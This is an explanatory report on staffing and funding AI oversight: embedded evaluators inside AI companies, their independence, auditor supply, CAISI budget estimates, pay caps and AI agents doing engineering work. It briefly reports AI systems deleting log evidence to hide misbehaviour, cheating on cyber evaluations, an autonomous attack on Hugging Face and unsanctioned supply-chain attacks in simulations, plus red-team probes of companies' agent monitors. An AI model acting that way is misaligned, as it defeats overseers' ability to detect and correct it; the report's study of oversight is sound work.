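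Small research grants are a poor way to pay for this security work. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of research by how much solving the problem would reduce severe harm and how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. Eight areas scored high on reducing harm but low on progress, including access control, supplier security, and management of the encryption keys that unlock stored weights. Only about one in ten of the researchers invited took part, and many areas got only a handful of ratings, so the exact ranking means little. But the result makes sense, because a company has to rebuild its own systems to protect its weights, which an outside researcher cannot do for it.

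Most of these jobs are therefore at the AI companies. Anthropic advertises for software security engineers and AI reliability engineers who can build systems, and UK AISI also wants people with that ability. Anthropic's advertisements don't show how many such engineers it has or how they divide their time between protecting models and helping to train new ones.

### Evaluators inside the companies

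Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before its release. Embedded assessors instead work inside the company, with access meant to resemble an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that late tests miss some of the most serious risks, because a dangerous model may do harm inside the company long before release. The risk also depends heavily on whether the company monitors every copy in use. Apollo, which evaluates models for deception, cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

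Two short placements suggest how much a few people can find when working inside an AI company. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI and also found several new ones. The two exercises took nine person-weeks in total. An outside team would have needed a copy of each monitoring system before it could start.

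On 15 October Anthropic announced that a six-person METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team has company equipment and desks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports. Anthropic can, however, require the team to remove some sensitive information.

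OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work. The table gives the terms of three of the arrangements.

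| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected evaluations and records |
| Limits on publishing | Some redactions | Redactions; staff conversations need confirmation | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |

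The OpenAI terms are much narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce staff can read models' raw reasoning and request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the team's access "scoped", meaning that OpenAI and Apollo agreed in advance what Apollo's team may see. The team cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can still disclose the refusal.

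Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees are valuable because they tell assessors what they are missing. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees whom it has not approved in advance. The terms still fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

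Embedding also changes which engineers an evaluator needs. OpenAI provides Transluce with computing, devices and infrastructure, so Transluce needs fewer reliability engineers of its own for this project, but it relies on records that OpenAI's systems produce. METR warned in October that AI systems could start covering up their own misbehaviour, and said companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems. If an agent deletes evidence from a log, an assessor who cannot tell whether the log is complete may give the company a clean report. Detecting such deletions takes a security engineer, and probably a more senior one than a conventional evaluation does.

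### What embedding costs in independence

METR published its first results from inside Anthropic on 5 November. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models had been low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, so the arrangement evidently left METR free to disagree in public.

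The public cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what had been removed.

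The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review but removed nothing. The embedded team had stronger rights and saw far more, but readers got a smaller share of its evidence. An assessor with deep access will come across more trade secrets, so this is not necessarily a sign of bad faith. But as access improves, the public has to rely more on the assessor's judgement and honesty.

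Any of the four companies in METR's spring pilot could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships affected the pilot's design and some smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant. An auditor with a legal right to return the next year would have less reason to protect those relationships.

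*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted.

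The last objection is the hardest to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company, cannot ask its supervisor to leave. The objection about social ties is weaker than it looks, because nearly everyone able to assess a frontier model has worked or studied with people at these companies. Excluding them all would leave independent auditors who cannot do the job.

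METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the frontier ones, but the companies do give it large amounts of free model time. METR could not easily replace that time, and its research would be much harder if a company stopped providing it. Careers may be a subtler problem, because an assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to be agreeable. This may be why OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods".

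The EU AI Office could in principle appoint a group like METR as one of its independent experts, which would back the group's skill with the Commission's legal powers.

### Where the new auditors will come from

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These steps implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline, so the auditors will start work without knowing exactly which standards to apply.

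Six assessors at each of six companies would take 36 people, more than all the technical staff METR named in November. METR already works at two of the six, and OpenAI has also taken on three other specialist groups. If the remaining companies want evaluators with the same experience, they will have to share evaluators or recruit from one another's evaluation teams.

Large consultancies are the obvious alternative. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, or 40 times CAISSI's budget. Half of that $400 million would pay for 400 staff at $500,000 each.

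Accenture would have to recruit most of those people, and oversight bodies are likely to lose some candidates to it. A security engineer who wants to examine frontier models can now work there instead of accepting a government salary or joining an AI company. The money could still help oversight bodies in the long run if Accenture trains engineers from banks and software companies who later move into government.

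However, an auditing business that grows up on Anthropic's investment could easily come to depend on the company. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. It also acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. A levy on all AI companies, paid into a common fund that chooses the auditors, would make an auditor's income less dependent on any one company's approval.

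Companies could find auditors for ordinary security fairly quickly. Many firms already check who can access a client's sensitive systems, how the client stores its encryption keys and whether it removes the accounts of people who leave. METR, for example, has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside auditor has examined the design of its security controls. An auditor with that background could check much of what protects a model's weights.

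The same auditor could not judge whether a model would try to escape human control. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring this, and that people talk about "auditing" as if the science were more advanced than it is. Until a standard exists, a consultancy cannot train hundreds of people to apply it. For now this work depends on a small number of researchers, and extra money will mostly raise the cost of hiring them.

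### Whether an engineer inside an AI company is lost to safety

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The advice in the title matters to oversight bodies and non-profits because it is addressed to many of the people they would most like to hire.

Engineers have good reasons to leave AI companies. A company decides what its employees work on and what they may publish, so an engineer who finds a serious problem may be unable to warn anyone outside. Much reliability work also speeds up AI development directly. An engineer who halves a training cluster's downtime helps the company finish its next model sooner, whatever the engineer thinks about safety. If Anthropic is now developing AI twice as fast as a year ago, its reliability engineers are presumably partly responsible.

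The case for staying at an AI company is strongest for security engineers. METR's employee could find weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks, but only Anthropic's staff can fix them and keep them from recurring. Nobody outside a company can guard its model weights. Embedded assessors also need employees who know where the problems are and want to discuss them, and they will find fewer if everyone who worries about safety has left.

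Whether a security engineer does more good by leaving a company for a non-profit depends largely on who would replace them. Suppose the company takes six months to fill the post, and the new engineer is 90 percent as good. Over three years, the company loses the equivalent of nine months of the first engineer's work: six while the post is empty and three because the replacement is less effective. A non-profit that could not otherwise have filled its post gains three years of work. Leaving then does more good unless a year of the engineer's work is more than four times as valuable at the company as at the non-profit.

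It could well be worth that much for someone in charge of protecting the weights of a leading model, but almost certainly not for one of many engineers who maintain a company's office network. The non-profit would also gain much less if it had another good candidate. The calculation changes again if many people leave at once, because a company that lost a third of its security team in a month could not replace them within six months, and its models would be easier to steal in the meantime.

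The argument is different for a reliability engineer who thinks AI development is moving too fast. That engineer may see the work itself as harmful, and would then count even a six-month gap before a replacement arrives as a reason to leave. Someone who thinks a careful company should stay ahead of careless ones would count the same gap as a loss. The two disagree about whether the company's progress is good for the world, which staffing figures can't settle.

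Engineers who follow Bengio's advice also need jobs to move to. METR lists only a few openings for reliability and security engineers. CAISSI was not hiring in late September, and Collin Burns's removal suggests that a career at Anthropic may now count against a candidate there. UK AISI was recruiting in the summer, but at less than half of Anthropic's pay. These groups and the new auditing firms could probably hire a few dozen engineers from the frontier companies. If several hundred left, many would go to banks and cloud companies, where they would neither speed up frontier AI nor help oversee it.

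## Estimates of what an adequate oversight body would cost

Two think tanks have estimated that an adequately staffed US oversight body would cost between $67 million and $155 million a year. CAISI gets about $10 million. Higher pay for the engineers who run and protect its systems would add only a few million dollars, but federal law limits what the centre can pay them, whatever its budget.

### The Institute for Progress model

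The most detailed estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. In 2026 it listed the tasks that the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary had given CAISI, grouped them into four workstreams and estimated the staff each would need. It estimated that a limited centre costing $26 million a year could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, while an equipped centre costing $84 million could carry out every listed task.

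IFP assumed a salary of $195,200, the General Schedule maximum in Washington in 2025. To cover benefits and running costs, it multiplied this by 1.8, a ratio taken from NIST's accounts, and got about $350,000 per post. Dividing each workstream's cost by $350,000 gives its approximate number of posts.

| Workstream | Yearly cost | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
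| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings and work with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | about 149 |

The other $32 million pays for support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing. IFP allowed one support post for every six to ten technical ones, then added 10 percent for overheads. It set contracts and grants at 10 percent of the result and computing at 8 percent. With one support post for every ten technical posts, the sum is:

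$52.0 million × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.18 ≈ $74 million

A ratio of one to six gives about $79 million. The published ratios therefore leave $5 million to $10 million of the $84 million unexplained. IFP also describes $84 million as the least the centre would need in one place and as an upper limit in another, so the figure is best read as a round estimate.

The total depends mostly on the number of posts and the cost of each, because IFP calculated nearly everything else as a percentage of the combined cost of the posts. If a post cost $250,000 instead of $350,000, the total would fall from $84 million to $60 million. Doubling the computing budget would add only about $5 million.

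Even so, the computing budget looks low. The thief who stole METR's access key used model time at a rate of about $10 million a year, and METR at first saw nothing unusual in the traffic. Free model time from AI companies would reduce this cost, but the centre would then depend on the companies it tests.

IFP also expected that evaluations, once built, could run for many years before needing major updates, which would free their builders for other work. Recent results from UK AISI make this unlikely. It found that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months, and in July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Tests need rebuilding when they become too easy or when models can pass them by cheating, so the $24.6 million workstream would probably have to continue at close to full size.

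IFP's published breakdown has no separate line for engineers who keep the centre's own systems running and secure. At METR, such engineers make up a little over a tenth of the technical staff. The same share of 149 posts would be about 18 engineers.

### A check against NIST's own request

The government's plans allow a rough check on IFP's costs. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $16.05 million for CAISI, on top of $11 million, to create 34 posts, or about $472,000 per post. IFP's equipped centre would have roughly 164 to 174 posts, including support staff, at about $480,000 to $510,000 each. The two figures are close, but they are not fully independent because IFP took its running-cost ratio from NIST.

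NIST, the centre's parent institute, would divide the money differently. Pay and benefits account for only $5.1 million of the increase in the first year, partly because NIST expects the new posts to be empty for a quarter of that year. Research contracts would take $3.0 million, other outside services $2.1 million, and equipment $1.8 million. NIST budgeted $143,913 or $169,279 for most of the technical posts, so IFP's assumed salary is 15 to 36 percent higher than what NIST plans to pay.

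The 34 posts include five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. No post has "reliability" or "security engineer" in its title. The closest matches are probably the three IT specialists, though some of the four research engineers may also do reliability or security engineering.

With the extra money, NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and 12 in 2029 instead of five. The number of published reports is a poor measure of what the money would buy, because the centre shares some of its most important results only with companies and officials.

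### Ten million or fifteen million

IFP put CAISI's budget for fiscal year 2026 at $15 million, while most other accounts give $10 million. Both figures are right. The appropriation was $10 million, and IFP added half of a $10 million loan that covered 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund for computing projects. The loan period ended in September 2026, so if CAISI had used the $5 million for salaries, it would then have had to find that money elsewhere.

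Congress's instructions, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gave at least $55 million to NIST's work on AI, including "up to" $10 million for the centre, so the centre could receive less than $10 million.

Congress has not yet settled funding for fiscal year 2027, which began in October. A temporary law funds the government until 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Under such a law, agencies normally continue at about the previous year's funding level and cannot start new programmes, so NIST will probably have to wait to fill the 34 posts even if Congress eventually pays for them.

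Proposals for the centre's budget differ by a factor of more than seven. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives the highest estimate and also puts the cost of setting up an enlarged centre at $155 million to $275 million. Its version would have its own high-security computing facilities, whereas IFP's estimate covers only yearly costs. Roll Call reported that Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the funding in his House bill, H.R. 9363, from $20 million a year to $100 million, but withdrew it. A broader House bill on AI would provide $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

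| Budget or proposal | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| CAISI's 2026 appropriation | up to $10 million |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million |
| IFP, limited centre | $26 million |
| President's 2027 request | $27 million |
| IFP, equipped centre | $84 million |
| UK AISI's present funding | about $86 million |
| Broader House AI bill | $100 million |
| FAS, enlarged centre | $67–155 million, plus set-up |

UK AISI's budget is almost the same as IFP's figure for an equipped centre. This match is weaker support for the estimate than it seems, because IFP compared its staffing levels with UK AISI's when it built the model.

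### Hiring, departures and headcount

A budget for 149 posts doesn't mean that 149 people will be at work. If N is this year's headcount, h is the number of people hired each year and q is the share who leave each year, then:

next year's headcount = N + h − qN

The headcount stops changing when hires equal departures, which happens at:

N = h ÷ q

A body that hires 30 people a year and loses 25 percent of its staff each year can sustain a staff of 120. If it loses 40 percent each year, it can sustain only 75, and it would need to hire 48 people a year to stay at 120.

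None of the three oversight bodies has published a departure rate. Turnover at British security companies is about 12 percent a year, and at that rate 30 hires a year would sustain a staff of 250. If everyone served a two-year term, about half would leave each year, and the same hiring would sustain a staff of 60.

A one-year hiring freeze can leave an oversight body short of staff three years after hiring resumes. If a body of 120 people hires nobody for a year and loses its usual 25 percent, it shrinks to 90. When it starts hiring 30 people a year again, it grows to about 98 after one year, 103 after two and 107 after three, because people keep leaving while it rebuilds. A group of 18 reliability and security engineers would lose four or five people during a one-year freeze, and everyone else's tests depend on these engineers.

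The equation also shows that IFP's $84 million would be hard to spend quickly. If CAISSI has 35 staff and loses 25 percent a year, it would have to hire about 58 people a year to reach 149 in three years, and then 37 a year to stay at that size. If it hired 30 a year, it would never have more than 120 staff.

### The price of a pay rise

Paying 100 engineers an extra $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year. An engineer at CAISSI's maximum salary would then earn $397,200, near the middle of the $325,000 to $485,000 range Anthropic has advertised for a reliability engineer in the United States. Anthropic would also offer shares. Matching the top of its range plus $200,000 a year in shares would mean paying each engineer about $488,000 a year above CAISSI's maximum salary, or about $49 million a year for 100.

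The $20 million is twice CAISSI's appropriation, equal to the full amount H.R. 9363 would authorise, and less than a quarter of IFP's $84 million. Entering the raise in IFP's model would give a much higher figure, because the model multiplies salaries by 1.8. That figure would be too high, since a raise increases pension contributions and some payroll taxes but not other overheads such as office space.

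Whether a general raise is worth the money depends on how scarce good candidates are. If a raise cut yearly departures from 40 to 25 percent, 30 hires a year would sustain 120 people instead of 75. Raising pay for all 120 would cost $24 million, or about $533,000 for each of the 45 extra people, on top of their ordinary cost. Without the raise, the body could sustain 120 people by hiring 18 more a year. If each of those 18 needed six months of training, the lost time would cost about $3.2 million. Extra recruiting is far cheaper where there are plenty of suitable applicants.

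The government may not attract 18 more suitable applicants a year for senior reliability and security engineering jobs at any salary it now offers. Giving the $200,000 raise to only 18 such engineers would cost $3.6 million, which is 4 percent of the budget of IFP's equipped centre but 36 percent of CAISSI's current funding.

### Why a small sum can be out of reach

The usual pay cap would prevent CAISI from paying those raises even if Congress gave it the $3.6 million. A law reproduced in FindLaw's *Hiring critical technical experts* lets NIST exceed the cap and pay scientists and engineers up to the Vice President's salary, but it covers no more than 15 hires across the whole institute and expires in August 2027.

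H.R. 9363 would give the centre 15 such posts of its own (House Science Committee, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The Vice President's salary was $255,800 in 2021. Even if it has risen since, the exception allows a raise much closer to $60,000 than to $200,000. Fifteen raises of $60,000 would cost $900,000 a year, so cost is a poor explanation for the limit of 15. Congress may be more worried about fairness to other federal employees, or about other agencies asking for the same exception. The broader House bill would also allow salaries above the normal limits.

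Another obstacle is that Congress usually approves spending a year at a time, while a permanent employee is a commitment for many years. H.R. 9363 would authorise funds through fiscal year 2032, but the centre's legal basis would end five years after the bill became law.

IFP suggests several sources of money that would not need a new appropriation. NIST could move money within its main research account, which IFP puts at about $1.1 billion and describes as roughly 70 percent flexible. But the President's 2027 request would cut that account to $729 million, and NIST plans to take $30 million from quantum research and $20 million from biotechnology. Managers would find it hard to defend large raises for AI engineers while other laboratories were losing their equipment budgets. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-time expenses, which could pay for a secure test platform but is unsuitable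 for the salaries of the people who run it.

IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a non-profit foundation to take money from companies and charities for projects such as fellowships at NIST. This could avoid some of the problems with appropriations, but if AI companies paid for the fellowships, CAISI's testers would depend financially on the firms they examine, much as commercial auditors do.

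The President's science adviser, the chairman of the House science committee and OpenAI have all called for the centre to get more money or resources, but none of them has much power to ensure that its funding arrives on time.

### How much of the engineering AI agents can do

Pay caps do not apply to AI agents, so a centre that cannot offer an engineer $400,000 could spend that amount on running agents instead, if they could do the engineer's work.

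AI models can already do part of the work of reliability and security engineers. In July 2026, UK AISI's engineers described using frontier models to search their research platform for misconfigurations, such as a storage folder that anyone can open. Finding these is a large part of ordinary cloud security. Agents can also write the files a cloud provider uses to build servers, and tell apart evaluation runs that failed because a machine broke and runs in which the model failed.

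Shared software reduces the work further. UK AISI has published parts of the system it uses to run evaluations, and other oversight bodies can copy them instead of writing their own. One of its tools saves computing by stopping an evaluation once the result is precise enough. Another, Transect, helps people follow what an agent did over a long task and decide what to examine closely.

How much staff time agents save depends on how long people spend checking them. Suppose agents take over 60 percent of an engineer's work, and checking it takes time equal to 10 percent of the original work. Each job then needs half as much of the engineer's time:

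1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 2

Eighteen engineers could do the work of 36. If agents took over 90 percent of the work and checking still took 10 percent of the original time, each engineer could do five times as much and would spend half their time checking.

Skimping on the checks is dangerous. METR lost its access key through a flaw in largely AI-written software. In September UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people will install. An agent that maintains an evaluation platform needs access to the platform's servers and logs, and it could use the same access to hide something. The most capable agents come from the companies whose models the platform tests, so a body that uses them would partly rely on a company's model to guard the tests of that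 model's successor.

These risks are a reason to limit an agent's permissions and have people approve its changes, but a much weaker reason to avoid agents altogether. Human engineers also make mistakes, and a small team will miss faults that a continuous automated search would find. UK AISI's search for misconfigurations is a good early use of agents because a person can confirm each reported fault before changing anything.

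Some work needs a person who can be held accountable for it. UK AISI gave its test agents open internet access, which posed a risk to outsiders, and its staff later had to explain that decision publicly. If the EU AI Office fines a company over a false answer, its officials may have to defend the evidence in court. Staff also have to be available when a test goes wrong at night. If each engineer is on call one week in six, a body needs six engineers who know its systems, however much agents help during the day.

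Agents are also creating work. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported on a string of outages at organisations including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US National Security Agency. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. But organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and hurried patches can break systems. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching.

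One attributed outage is weak evidence of a general shortage, but the mechanism is plausible. Installing patches without breaking anything is a reliability engineer's job. If AI finds flaws faster than it can safely fix them, banks and technology companies will want more of these engineers just as oversight bodies try to recruit them. If agents learn to install patches reliably, the extra demand could end within a few years.

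An oversight body must also patch its own systems, and each year it must run longer tests on more capable models. If AI agents double what each engineer can do but the amount of testing also doubles, the body will need as many engineers as before.
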